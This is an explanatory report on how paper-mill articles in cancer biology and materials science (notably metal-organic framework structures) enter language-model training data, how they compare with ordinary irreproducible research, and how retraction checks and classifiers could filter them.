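Answers about established treatments are better protected. Training data repeats the same advice in guidelines, textbooks and health websites, and a typical mill article about a gene does not contradict it. This protection is weaker for details about particular drugs. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common medical terms in The Pile, the collection that Alber's team altered, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest.

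A researcher choosing a gene to study is therefore more exposed to skewed answers than a patient asking about standard treatment. The researcher may spend months on an experiment that cannot work. Byrne and colleagues point out in their 2022 review that such failures are unlikely to be published. The next model would then be trained on the paper mill's claim but not on the experiment that contradicted it.

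## Are answers about materials science skewed?

Paper mills appear to have sold articles about invented materials as well as invented cancer findings. Nobody appears to have tested whether language models repeat the claims in these articles, so the evidence covers only the literature and how it reaches the models. Chemists can check some claims about materials by calculation, which is rarely possible for claims about little-studied genes. But calculations are better at finding impossible structures than false measurements, and users mostly ask about measured properties, such as how much gas a material can store.

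### A mill for crystal structures

Many of the suspect articles describe metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules join metal atoms together. Chemists study MOFs as a way to capture carbon dioxide, store energy and speed up chemical reactions. A mill can change the metal or the linking molecule from one article to the next as easily as it swaps genes and cancers in biomedical articles.

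In a study reported by Chemistry World, David Bimler, who investigates suspicious papers as Smut Clyde, identified about 800 articles from 2015 to 2022 that seemed to come from one mill. All the authors were doctors at Chinese hospitals, which may be why so many of the articles present a new crystal and then report that it treats a disease. *Polymer Papermillers Taking the Piss* (Smut Clyde, 2022) lists one article whose title describes an erbium framework as both a catalyst for converting carbon dioxide and a treatment for deafness in old age.

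The same electron-microscope image appears in articles about crystals of different metals, such as lanthanum and indium. Articles about MOFs as medicines cite work on software bugs. Some describe mice kept at 37 °C in 5% carbon dioxide, the conditions inside a cell incubator. The articles do not explain how the researchers gave an insoluble crystal to an animal. Bimler also overlaid graphs from eight articles, each supposedly showing how a different material lost weight as the temperature rose, and found them strikingly similar. Honest authors might make one of these mistakes, but they are unlikely to make the same ones across hundreds of articles. Still, no business has admitted producing the articles.

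The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC) runs the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds more than 1.25 million crystal structures. CCDC (2025) traced 992 of them to articles on Bimler's list.

| Outcome by December 2025 | Structures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Journal retracted the article, and CCDC retracted the structure | 686 | 69% |
| Publisher and CCDC had no current concerns about the data | 39 | 4% |
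| No final decision, so CCDC kept the entry without 3D coordinates | 267 | 27% |

The 992 structures make up only 0.08% of the database. If all 992 were among its roughly 100,000 MOF-like structures, they would make up about 1% of that group.

A mill's article can contain genuine data. According to CCDC's *November 2023 Update on Our Ongoing Investigations* (2023), Bimler's study called the articles fabricated but did not claim that the crystal data were. The clearest evidence against the data concerns 36 structures. To find a crystal's structure, researchers fire X-rays at it and list the brightness of thousands of reflections. For each of these 36 structures, the list was almost identical to that of another entry with a different chemical formula. Even two measurements of the same crystal would normally differ slightly, so a near-identical list suggests copying.

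CCDC removed all the implicated structures from its ready-made data subsets in June 2022, less than two months after it began investigating. But it had retracted only 209 of the structures by April 2023 and 672 by December 2024. A developer who downloaded a current subset in 2023 would have avoided hundreds of suspect structures that a check for retractions would have missed.

### The wrong microscope

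Bimler's articles cover one area of chemistry, and nobody appears to have estimated the share of mill articles in all of materials science. Chemistry World's *All paper mills articles* lists another large case, in which the journal *Materials Today: Proceedings* withdrew 500 papers from conferences that may never have taken place. The broadest search so far looked for a different warning sign, articles that name a microscope that doesn't match their images.

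Scanning electron microscopes often print their make and model in a banner under each image. *Widespread misidentification of scanning electron microscope instruments* (Richardson, Moon and colleagues, 2025) compared these banners with the microscope named in the article's text. It started with 1,067,108 articles published in 50 journals from 2010 to early 2023. Of these, 174,046 contained images from scanning electron microscopes, and software could read a banner in 11,314.

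| Microscope named in the article | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the banner | 6,115 | 54.0% |
| Different make or model | 2,400 | 21.2% |
| None | 2,799 | 24.7% |

Failing to name the microscope more likely indicates sloppy work than fraud, as Chemistry World notes. Naming the wrong one is harder to explain, although an honest team might copy its methods section from an older paper and forget that the laboratory had bought a new instrument. Richardson and colleagues read 150 of the mismatched articles in full. One was their own labelling error, and 32 had used several microscopes but named only some of them. If the same proportions hold for all 2,400 mismatched articles, about 17% of all the articles studied named a wrong microscope with no such explanation.

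The figure of 21.2% does not apply to all of materials science, because the researchers picked journals that had already drawn complaints on PubPeer and most articles have no readable banner. Their method also caught only 13 of 45 mismatches that PubPeer users had reported, and they conclude from this that the problem could be more than twice as common. But most of the missed articles had unreadable banners or unusual captions, so they were never in the group of 11,314. The method therefore undercounts articles that misidentify their microscope, but this does not show that their share is higher than 21.2%.

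Some of the mismatches point to mills. Images in 119 articles carried the name of Amirkabir University in Tehran, but only 65 of the articles had an author there, and 52 named the wrong microscope model. Authors can pay another university to take their microscope images, but that would not explain the wrong model. The researchers also found the same odd wording in different articles. They conclude that mass production explains many of the mismatches, but do not estimate how many.

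The pattern by country differs from the one in cancer research. Articles with authors in China made up a smaller share of the mismatches than of all articles containing such images, while articles with authors in Iran were 6.3 times as likely to have a mismatch as articles without authors there. A classifier trained on cancer articles from Chinese hospitals might therefore miss much of the suspect work in materials science.

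A model that learns the wrong microscope for an experiment has learned nothing harmful. The mismatch matters because other errors may accompany it. Richardson and colleagues looked for a common mistake in measuring the band gap, the energy that a material's electrons need to absorb light and move freely. The band gap helps determine whether a material suits a solar cell. Researchers plot a quantity y, calculated from how much light the material absorbs, against the energy E of the light, and fit a straight line:

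y = A × (E − band gap)

The band gap is the energy at which the line reaches y = 0. Some authors instead read the energy where the line meets the bottom of the graph, even if the y-axis does not start at zero. If the axis starts at y₀, the error is y₀/A, where A is the slope of the line. With A = 10 and an axis starting at −2, a true band gap of 3.2 electronvolts is read as 3.0. An axis starting above zero would make the result too high.

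This mistake was about 1.8 times as common in articles with the wrong microscope as in those with the right one. Honest researchers make it too, so it is a sign of carelessness. It can make values too high or too low, and programs that collect band gaps from papers could copy the wrong values into a dataset without analyzing the graphs.

In some of the mismatched articles, PubPeer users have also reported altered X-ray diffraction patterns, which are graphs whose peaks identify a crystalline material. Nobody appears to have counted the reused or AI-generated diffraction patterns and micrographs across the field. Mills hardly need an image generator for diffraction patterns, because ordinary software can calculate one from any known structure.

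### What materials models learn from

An early language model for materials science was trained on papers screened for topic but not for retractions or fraud. Gupta, Zaki and colleagues (2021), in *MatSciBERT*, downloaded about a million articles, labelled 500 abstracts by hand and trained classifiers to pick out papers on glasses and ceramics, metallic glasses, alloys, and cement and concrete. They then trained the small model on 153,978 papers from Elsevier journals, about 285 million words in total.

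MatSciBERT labels terms and sorts papers but does not hold conversations, and far more capable models have replaced it. Its training started from the weights of SciBERT, an earlier model whose training papers were 82% biomedical. A materials science model can therefore be affected by paper-mill articles from biomedicine as well as materials science.

Many other systems learn from datasets that programs have extracted from papers. One of these, *DigiMOF*, contains recipes for making MOFs. According to NNNS Chemistry blog's *Metal-organic frameworks digitized* (2022), the dataset's makers started with about 100,000 MOF entries in the Cambridge database, used the links there to download the articles, and ran a program to extract the details. This would include any mill article with an entry, unless someone had removed the entry or screened the articles separately. The blog post appeared in May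 2022, a month before CCDC removed the implicated structures from its subsets, so the dataset may well have included some of them, though nobody appears to have checked.

Extracting data from papers also adds errors. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) searched 200 randomly chosen materials papers for band gaps. People found them in the published versions of 37 papers. Adding every paper in which at least one AI tool reported a band gap raised the total to 149. The tools may have found values that people missed, but some of the 112 extra papers could be false alarms.

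Materials scientists now mostly use general models. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (Pei, Yin and Zhang, 2025) lists the GPT, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Claude and DeepSeek families, all of which now have newer versions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers of these models removed retracted materials papers from the training data, but the filters for Olmo 3 did not remove such papers.

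### From a recycled graph to a recommendation

No one has published a case of a fabricated materials claim traced all the way to a model's answer. A false claim about heat resistance could travel as follows:

1. A mill's article describes a new zinc framework. The text gives 420 °C as the temperature at which it breaks down, based on a graph copied from another article.
2. The Cambridge database adds the structure, with a link to the article.
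3. A program follows the link and stores the name of the framework, the property and the number.
4. Researchers train a model on thousands of such entries to predict how well other frameworks resist heat.
5. A user asks a chatbot for a framework that can withstand hot exhaust gas. The chatbot consults the dataset or the prediction model and recommends the zinc framework, or a similar one.

Each step has real examples. *MOFSimplify* (2021) offers prediction models trained on stability data from about 3,000 MOFs. Chung and Lah (2026) report in *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* that a widely used MOF database also includes stability estimates from machine learning.

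The recycled graph, which is the best evidence of fraud, is gone by the third step. A retraction may not help either. CCDC's *Retractions in the Cambridge Structural Database* (2025) explains that CCDC deletes the atomic coordinates and compound name from a retracted entry and links to the retraction notice. But these edits don't change the extracted dataset or the prediction model.

Copied data can make a model's predictions less accurate without necessarily making them too high. If a mill used the same graph for eight frameworks with different metals, the dataset would contain eight identical temperatures, and a model trained on them would underestimate the metal's effect. Claims about performance are more likely to be exaggerated, because a mill has little reason to fabricate poor results for a catalyst.

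As with lists of promising biomarkers, recommendations can greatly enlarge a small bias of this kind. Suppose a dataset has 990 genuine catalysts, ten of them with yields above 95%, and ten fabricated ones, all with reported yields above 95%. The fabricated catalysts are 1% of the dataset, so they would barely change a chatbot's answer about the average yield. But they are half of the catalysts with the highest reported yields, so a chatbot asked for the best ones would be wrong half the time.

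Errors in crystal structures have had a similar effect. Chung and Lah cite a re-examination of the top materials from eight computational searches of large MOF databases. It found that 52% of those materials were chemically invalid, for example because atoms were missing or electrical charges did not balance. These were mistakes in preparing or generating the structures, not signs of fraud. A missing atom can make a material appear to hold more gas, and a search for the best material will then select it. The same databases are increasingly used to train models that design new materials.

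### What a calculation can catch

Many journals require authors to run a crystal structure through checkCIF, a program that looks for errors. *Pathological crystal structures* (Raymond and Girolami, 2023) explains that the program can find unusual bond lengths, atoms impossibly close together and symmetry that the authors overlooked. Passing the check does not prove that anyone grew the crystal. The crystallographer Sylvain Bernès told Chemistry World that software for fabricating the X-ray data is available, and that checking a structure takes longer than faking one.

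The elements reported in a crystal structure are particularly hard to verify. X-rays scatter from electrons, so atoms with similar numbers of electrons look alike. As a rough rule, crystallographers cannot easily distinguish two elements whose atomic numbers differ by less than 10%. Copper (29) and zinc (30) differ by about 3%, so a mill could relabel a genuine copper crystal as a zinc one and the data would still fit fairly well. Such relabeling is one possible origin of the 36 structures with near-identical reflections.

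Chemists also make this kind of error honestly. A 2007 article described a new compound of carbon, nitrogen and other elements, but the compound was borax, a common mineral. The chemists had mistaken boron for carbon and oxygen for nitrogen. None of their ingredients contained boron, which may have leached out of a glass container. Raymond and Girolami accept this as an honest mistake. But the article also reported a chemical analysis in which the percentages of carbon and nitrogen matched the wrong formula perfectly. Borax contains neither element, so Raymond and Girolami conclude that the chemists made up the analysis. The chemists later retracted the article.

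The table combines these examples with some general reasoning about what each kind of check can do.

| Problem | Would a check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Impossible bond length | Yes, checkCIF looks for this |
| Missing hydrogen atom | Often, with tools built for MOFs |
| One metal relabelled as its neighbour | Sometimes, if a chemist notices that the compound makes no sense |
| X-ray data copied from another entry | Only by comparing entries across the database |
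| Surface area far larger than the pores allow | Usually, because software can estimate the area from the structure |
| Exaggerated but possible surface area | No, because the calculation shows only what a perfect crystal could have |
| Catalytic yield of 95% that was really 40% | No, unless someone repeats the reaction |

Some newer tools compare a structure with the article that reported it. *LitMOF* (2025) uses language models to read the article and repair the structure. It corrected 12.8% to 24.4% of the structures that a leading database had labelled ready for use, depending on how the workflow treated solvent and ions. This works for honest errors because the article is usually right. With a mill article, the tool could change an invented structure to match the invented text.

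### Easier to check, but less studied

A chemist who doubts a claim about a material can calculate some of its properties, compare its X-ray data with other database entries or follow the recipe, whereas a biologist who doubts that a gene promotes stomach cancer usually has to repeat experiments on living cells or animals. But chemists may not have made these checks. Richardson and colleagues cite two studies that found widespread problems in reproducing measurements of metal-organic frameworks (MOFs) and hydrogen-storage materials.

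Research on detecting bad papers has concentrated on biomedicine. Chen and colleagues built their system for recognising retracted articles around biomedical articles, partly because retractions are more common in that field. *THEMIS* (2026), a test of whether AI models can recognise fraud in scientific papers, drew the 879 papers for its artificial examples from PubMed Central. Its makers also reviewed 1,432 retracted papers but could confirm only 41 that matched their definitions of fraud.

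Researchers could test models by asking about the claimed properties of materials whose crystal structures were retracted, and of similar materials with sound data. The Cambridge database contained 1,173 retracted structures in May 2025, and CCDC keeps a list of them. Researchers would need the original articles or an older copy of the database, because CCDC has deleted the compound names from the retracted entries.

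Researchers should also test models with and without the retraction label. When CCDC retracts an entry, it adds a line saying so to the downloadable file, and models seem to respond to labels this plain. Thelwall tested three models on a set of supposedly sound papers that accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. The models recognised the retraction in eight of the nine cases. A dataset that contains only the name of a framework and its breakdown temperature has no such label.

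## Do paper-mill articles distort a model more than ordinary unreliable research does?

Across biomedicine, paper-mill articles probably do not distort a model more than ordinary unreliable research does. Honest laboratories publish many findings that others cannot reproduce, and studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Both problems push the literature towards positive claims, as paper mills do, and they affect far more papers. But mill articles cluster on certain subjects, where they may do more damage than ordinary unreliable research.

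### Findings that other laboratories cannot repeat

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. None of the papers gave enough detail to repeat an experiment without asking the authors. By 2021 the researchers had completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers.

Researchers who repeated published studies judged 97 positive effects by five criteria, such as whether the repeat was statistically significant in the same direction. Only 39 of the effects (40%) met at least three. The median effect was 85% smaller in the repeats than in the original papers, and 92% of the effects shrank. If the original errors had been random, about half the effects should have grown, so honest research can have a systematic bias too.

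Other replication projects had similar results.

| Project | What researchers tried to confirm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer (2011) | Published findings behind 67 of its own projects, mostly on cancer | Matched in 20% to 25% of projects |
| Amgen (2012) | 53 landmark cancer papers | 6 confirmed (11%) |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology (2021) | 97 positive effects | 40% met most criteria |
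| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) | Experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers | 15% to 45%, depending on the criterion |

A failed repeat does not prove that the original finding was false, since the second laboratory may have missed an important detail. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen also published too little of their data for outsiders to check their results. Still, failures outnumbered successes in all four projects.

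A laboratory can also get misleading results by using the wrong cells. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026) describes a liver cancer study that relied mainly on the cell line SMMC-7721. Genetic tests have matched that line to HeLa cells, which came from a cervical tumour. An honest team that did not know this could run every experiment properly and still draw false conclusions about liver cancer.

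### Studies that nobody published

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's results for 74 antidepressant trials with the articles published about them. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published, 11 were published as positive, and three were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, although the agency considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

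That difference did not require anyone to invent patients. A model trained on the articles would learn too favourable a picture of the drugs even if every paper-mill article were removed from its training text.

Ordinary unreliable research may be a much larger problem than paper-mill articles, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a field has 100 papers with positive findings. Ten come from paper mills, which is close to the higher estimates for cancer research, and all ten findings are false. If only 40% of the other 90 papers' findings are true, 54 are false. Removing the mill articles would reduce the share of false findings only from 64% to 60%.

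The 40% figure comes from a small set of prominent papers, and some of the failed replications may have been wrong. If half of the 54 findings were true, the share would fall from 37% to 30%. Even then, the genuine papers would contain nearly three times as many false findings as the mill articles.

### Why a mill's errors are different

An unreliable experiment usually still contains some information. In the Reproducibility Project, about four in five positive effects went in the same direction when researchers repeated the experiments, compared with the half expected by chance. Many of the original effects therefore seem to have been real but exaggerated. A mill that runs no experiment can report a correct result only by luck or by copying a true finding.

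Errors in genuine papers are also more independent of each other. Two laboratories may both want a positive result, but they use different cells, chemicals and staff, and one may report that the effect is missing. A mill can sell the same conclusion to eight groups of authors. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of studies:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of studies, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Eight studies with ρ = 0.2 provide about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they provide only as much as a single study, and no evidence at all if that study is fabricated. Publication bias also correlates the errors of honest papers, so their ρ is above zero too.

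Paper-mill articles are also concentrated on particular subjects. *The landscape of biomedical research* mapped about 21 million PubMed abstracts by the similarity of their wording. It found 11,756 retracted papers that still had their original abstracts, about 0.06% of the total. The share was 4.2% in a region covering cancer drugs, marker genes and microRNA, which are known targets of mills. In one small part of that region it was 11.8%, roughly 200 times the average.

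Investigators have scrutinized these subjects closely, which probably explains some of the difference, and the map includes retractions for any reason. But a problem spread evenly through biomedicine would not produce such a dense cluster, and the papers around it have similar abstracts and may not have been investigated.

Paper mills can also increase their output faster than laboratories can, because they do not have to wait for cells or animals to grow. Richardson and colleagues found rapid growth in suspected mill articles, which is consistent with this, though better detection explains part of the growth. The replication projects covered mostly older papers, so the balance between the two problems may have changed since.

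### Are mill articles too obscure to matter?

Mill articles would be less worrying if hardly anyone cited them. The statistician Adrian Barnett and colleagues tested whether they are cited in the July 2026 analysis mentioned earlier, in which the cancer classifier flagged 12.3% of 33,159 papers from 20 leading molecular oncology journals. According to *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍* (许, 2026), a report in *China Science Daily*, *Nature Cancer* was the only journal with no flagged papers.

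Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that other papers cited the flagged articles 50% to 100% more often than the rest within one to three years of publication. The gap then narrowed. If the difference were 100%, the flagged 12.3% of papers would receive about 22% of all the citations.

Barnett's team believes that mills arrange many of the citations in flagged papers, because these papers often cite each other. Flagged papers supplied 57% of the citations to *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*. The team estimates that they raised the second journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% a year. This could mislead a developer who chooses journals by impact factor. BMC, which publishes both journals, has begun a review.

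The citations between flagged papers are weaker evidence than they seem. Papers on microRNA tend to cite other papers on microRNA, and the classifier may be partly detecting the subject rather than the mill. Popular subjects also attract more citations, but they should attract more readers too, and Rediff reports that the flagged papers had fewer readers and fewer online visits. Readers in China, however, may use copies on sites that the researchers did not count.

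Adam Day, the publishers' screening specialist, objected that the classifier also flags genuine papers. At 96% specificity, about 29% of the flags would be wrong. If those genuine papers had ordinary citation counts, the measured effect would be too small. A ratio of 2 for all flagged papers would mean a ratio of (2 − 0.29) / 0.71, or about 2.4, for the real mill articles. But if the genuine papers it flags are mostly on popular subjects, the real ratio could be lower than 2.

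Some other groups of suspect papers also have many citations. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* found 91 papers in *Molecular Cancer* with wrong gene sequences, which are a warning sign of a paper mill but not proof. Google Scholar listed 7,932 citations to these papers, an average of 87 each. Only ten of the 91 had published corrections, mostly for image problems.

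*Beyond Retractions* (2026) examined 120 publications by a suspect network of authors. They had a median of 41 citations, and only five had none. The study does not compare them with similar genuine papers, and some of the 120 were reviews, which usually attract more citations than experimental papers.

Papers are also cited outside academic research. McIntosh traced nearly 2,000 publications from an authorship-for-sale network and found that policy documents had cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines 12 and patents 480. A paper with a false author list may have sound findings, so these numbers do not measure how often false claims spread.

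Not all mill articles attract this much attention. The 1,182 retracted mill articles discussed earlier had a median of 11 citations. *Beyond genuine collaboration* cites an estimate that only about 0.15% of systematic reviews published from 2013 to 2024 directly cited a retracted mill article. This low rate is reassuring about known cases, but journals have not retracted most suspected mill articles. Many of these suspected articles also report laboratory work, which a review of patient trials would leave out anyway.

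Ordinary unreliable papers can be just as prominent as paper-mill articles. In journals with an impact factor above 20, papers whose findings Amgen could not confirm had an average of 248 citations, compared with 231 for those it could. In journals with impact factors from 5 to 19, the averages were 169 and 13. The samples were small, but there is no sign in them that other scientists had stopped citing the unreliable work. A high citation count therefore does not make paper-mill articles worse than ordinary unreliable research, though it removes one reason for ignoring them.

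### How a citation repeats a claim

A citation usually comes with a sentence about the cited paper, such as "gene A promotes the growth of stomach cancer". A developer who adds the citing paper to the training text therefore adds the claim again in different words. If 80 papers cite an article and half of them restate its finding, the claim appears in 41 documents instead of one.

Repetition across mill articles could determine whether a model learns a claim or forgets it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a model learned a fact only if the fact kept reappearing, and new wording worked about as well as exact repetition. If ten mill articles made the same claim and each was restated in 40 other papers, the claim would appear in 410 documents, or fewer if some papers cited several of the ten. That is within the range where planted text changed what models wrote in some of the earlier experiments.

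Many citations would add much less because they don't state the cited article's finding. A paper may cite seven articles after a sentence such as "microRNAs play important roles in cancer", which repeats a general pattern rather than a claim about one molecule. A citation sold by a mill may be unrelated to the paper it appears in. To measure the effect, researchers would have to read the citing sentences and count how many state the finding.

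Citations also continue after a retraction. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that 462 of 515 retracted papers (90%) were cited after retraction, and 182 (35%) were cited more often after it than before. The 35% figure partly depends on timing, because a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to be cited beforehand. But each later paper that repeats the finding without mentioning the retraction is another text from which a new model can learn it.

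### Can models recognise a weak study?

A model could limit the damage from both problems if it gave less weight to weak studies. Thelwall asked three open models whether articles from eight MDPI journals had clear errors in their methods, and told them to leave out any they were unsure about. The table combines the results for all eight journals.

| Model | Articles with a usable answer | Share said to have clear errors | Range across journals |
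|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33,879 | 99% | 97% to 100% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33,921 | 89% | 58% to 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25,916 | 80% | 58% to 86% |

A warning about nearly every article does not help anyone decide which ones to trust. When Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand, he found only two plausible errors, and those were too complicated for him to be sure. Some of the other reported errors were not errors, and some were trivial slips such as a missing decimal point. He did not test the models on comparable articles with known serious errors, so the results do not show whether the models would have described those differently.

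How strictly a model judges research seems to depend on what it is asked. GPT-4o-mini gave high marks to most of the retracted and doubtful papers it graded, and exaggerated trial abstracts misled models much less when the prompt told the models to check for exaggeration first. A user who asks whether gene A promotes stomach cancer doesn't tell the model to check.

A model can be good at predicting a study's results without being good at judging whether they are right. In BrainBench, a 2024 test, language models had to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. They averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for human experts. The task depends on familiarity with how published results usually look, which is what paper mills imitate. A model with this skill might rate a mill article as more plausible than a genuine study with a surprising result.

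A fairer test would be to have models predict the results of replications published after their training data ended, because that data may cover older projects such as the one in cancer biology. Researchers could add mill articles on the same subjects and measure how often the model assigned a higher probability to a finding that held up than to one that did not. They should also run the test without telling the model to look for problems. The models in these studies are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may do much better.

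### Size, direction and concentration

| | Ordinary unreliable research | Paper-mill articles |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Perhaps half or more of positive findings in some laboratory fields | Perhaps 7% to 10% of cancer papers, and probably less in most other fields |
| Direction | Mostly exaggerates effects | Mostly reports effects, with or without a real one |
| Concentration | Spread across biomedicine | Dense on some genes, molecules and cancers |
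| Correction | Independent laboratories may disagree | Articles from one template tend to agree |

The subject decides which problem is larger. Let u be the share of genuine papers with false findings, and f the share of mill articles among all papers on the subject. If every mill finding is false, mills contribute more false findings than genuine research when f is greater than u × (1 − f), or:

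f > u / (1 + u)

Mills would have to produce more than 37.5% of the papers if u is 60%, or more than 23% if u is 30%. The estimates for cancer research as a whole are well below both figures. The classifier flagged 22% of stomach cancer papers, which is close to the lower figure, though some of those flags are wrong. The mills' share of papers on a single molecule could exceed both figures, as in the earlier example of a gene with two genuine papers and eight fabricated ones.

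The formula counts every false finding equally. If most ordinary errors exaggerate a real effect while paper mills invent one, mill articles could do more harm even if there are fewer of them. But citations could strengthen either kind of error.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. Publication bias has already filled the literature with positive results, so a paper mill's report that a gene promotes cancer does not look unusual. A model trained on that literature would have little evidence in its training data against the mill's claim.

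## Can paper-mill articles be filtered out, marked or unlearned?

Developers can filter many paper-mill articles out of their training text, but they will also lose some sound papers. Checking for retractions is easy and accurate but misses nearly all mill articles. A classifier catches many more, but the honest papers it wrongly flags may come mainly from a few countries. Once a model has learned a false claim, current methods rarely remove it cleanly.

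### Removing retracted papers

The simplest step is to look for papers listed in the Retraction Watch database. Crossref, an organisation that registers the digital identifiers (DOIs) of journal articles, distributes the database for free and updates it every working day. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* explains that developers can download the whole file or look up individual papers through a programming interface. A developer could use it as follows:

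1. Download the file and keep only retractions, leaving out corrections and expressions of concern, which are formal warnings that a paper may be unreliable.
2. Merge records that refer to the same paper.
3. Search the training text for each paper's DOI, and then for its PubMed number.
4. Compare titles and years for documents that have neither number.
5. Delete or mark the matches, and repeat the search with a new copy of the file before training another model.

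In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) used DOIs and PubMed numbers to match a database of retracted papers to a citation index. The database copy of 30 October 2026 contained 62,735 retracted papers, 11,716 of them with a paper mill among the reasons for retraction. The index contained matches for 83% of the papers. Some of the rest were probably too new, since the index dated from January 2024. PubMed's own retraction labels are less complete than the database, and were missing from about one in nine of the retracted papers that had a PubMed number.

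Searching by title is also a good way to find retracted papers. Gracia searched peS2o for titles of at least 30 characters that were unique among the retracted papers, and 145 of the 150 matches checked were correct. The search found about a third of all the retracted papers and 48% of those in health and biology, so this step matters most for biomedical text.

Few developers seem to have checked their training data for retracted papers. Taylor and colleagues filtered some of Galactica's papers by journal, and the filters for Olmo 3 did not check for retractions. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023) describes a medical model trained on about 4.9 million full papers and 16 million abstracts. Its developers removed reference lists, tables, figures and non-English text, and used PubMed numbers to find duplicates. They could have used the same numbers to find retractions. At least one small project trained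 a model on arXiv preprints and left out those marked as withdrawn, but no developer of a large biomedical collection appears to have reported checking it against Retraction Watch.

Developers need to check for retractions repeatedly, because journals keep retracting papers. PubMed Central used to provide lists showing whether each of its articles had been retracted, according to its *FTP Service* page, but it removed those files in August 2026. PubMed Central's *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services* explains that the new service changes articles without giving them a new version number, and deletes files without notifying users. Developers have to compare the service's daily inventory with an earlier copy to find the changes.

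Matching also misses copies. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, authors post copies of their papers on other websites. In the same report, Caitlin Bakker, an expert on research tools at the University of Regina, says that publishers mark retractions in very different ways. Other pages also repeat the papers' findings. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 Wikipedia pages, though some of those pages may mention the retraction.

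But the main weakness, as the earlier estimates showed, is that journals have retracted so few mill articles.

### Filtering one million papers

A classifier can flag mill articles that no journal has retracted. Suppose a developer has one million cancer papers, 7% of them from mills, and uses a classifier with the 87% sensitivity and 96% specificity that Scancar's team measured in their first test. The results would be:

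- mill articles removed: 70,000 × 0.87 = 60,900
- mill articles left: 70,000 − 60,900 = 9,100
- genuine papers lost: 930,000 × 0.04 = 37,200

The share of mill articles would fall from 7% to 1%. If journals have retracted about one in 80 mill articles, a retraction check would remove fewer than 900 of the 70,000. The next table varies the assumptions.

| Mill share before | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mill articles removed | Genuine papers lost | Mill share after |
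|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 87% | 96% | 60,900 | 37,200 | 1.0% |
| 7% | 87% | 99% | 60,900 | 9,300 | 1.0% |
| 7% | 60% | 99.5% | 42,000 | 4,650 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 87% | 96% | 8,700 | 39,600 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 87% | 96% | 174,000 | 32,000 | 3.3% |

If the developer raised the score needed for a flag, as in the third row, the filter might remove far fewer genuine papers but leave in three times as many mill articles. Using the same filter on all of science would be a bad idea, as the fourth row shows. Where mill articles are rare, it would remove more than four genuine papers for every mill article. A classifier trained on cancer papers would also probably do worse in other fields.

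Losing 4% of genuine papers would hardly matter to a large model if the losses were spread evenly, but they would probably fall more heavily on honest papers about genes and microRNAs, which look most like the mill's. In the earlier example, a gene had seven mill articles, all positive, and five genuine papers, two of them positive. If the filter removed 87% of the mill articles and one in five of the genuine papers, about 51% of the remaining papers would be positive on average. That is much closer than the original 75% to the 40% among the genuine papers, even though the example assumes an unusually high rate of false alarms.

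The filter could also introduce a bias by flagging honest papers that report an effect more often than honest papers that don't, because mill abstracts nearly always report one. Nobody appears to have measured this.

### Who loses papers?

A classifier with an overall specificity of 96% can have very different specificities for different countries. Chinese teams wrote about 19% of the cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues screened. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the classifier wrongly flags one in five genuine papers from China and one in 100 from elsewhere. The total loss of genuine papers would be almost the same as in the first row of the table, but it would be spread very unevenly between countries.

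| Origin | Genuine papers | Wrongly removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 144,000 | 28,800 | 20% |
| Elsewhere | 785,000 | 7,850 | 1% |

Nearly four fifths of the lost papers would be Chinese. The model would lose sound evidence about stomach and liver cancer, which are especially common in East Asia. The authors would probably never find out, because a developer who deletes a paper from a training file has no reason to tell them. A journal that suspects a paper has to ask its authors for an explanation.

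Chen and colleagues found that using information about authors, institutions and journals raised their system's average F1 score from 0.67 to 0.76. To measure the bias from using this information, they compared the system's results for articles with similar titles and abstracts but authors, institutions or journals of different standing. They detected bias related to low-ranked journals for 46% of 2,192 test articles, to little-cited institutions for 13%, and to authors with low citation scores for 8%. Some of these differences may reflect real differences in quality, and Chen and colleagues do not treat them as proof of discrimination.

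Their attempts to reduce the bias also lowered the F1 score. In one setup, one model produced arguments for each article, another produced arguments against it and a third made the decision. The number of detected bias cases fell by 30% and the F1 score slipped to 0.74, but cases involving little-known authors and institutions increased. Giving the system related papers from PubMed removed 81% of the cases but cut the F1 score to 0.50.

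A filter that uses only the text can still disadvantage people who write in a second language. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes how developers used a language model to score about 1.8 million arXiv papers from 1 to 10 and kept the 356,000 that scored at least 8. The score covered fluent writing as well as rigour and evidence. An honest team could therefore lose points for awkward English, which a mill could avoid by using a chatbot. The developers were selecting good training examples, not looking for fraud, so their filter does not show how well a model would recognise mill articles.

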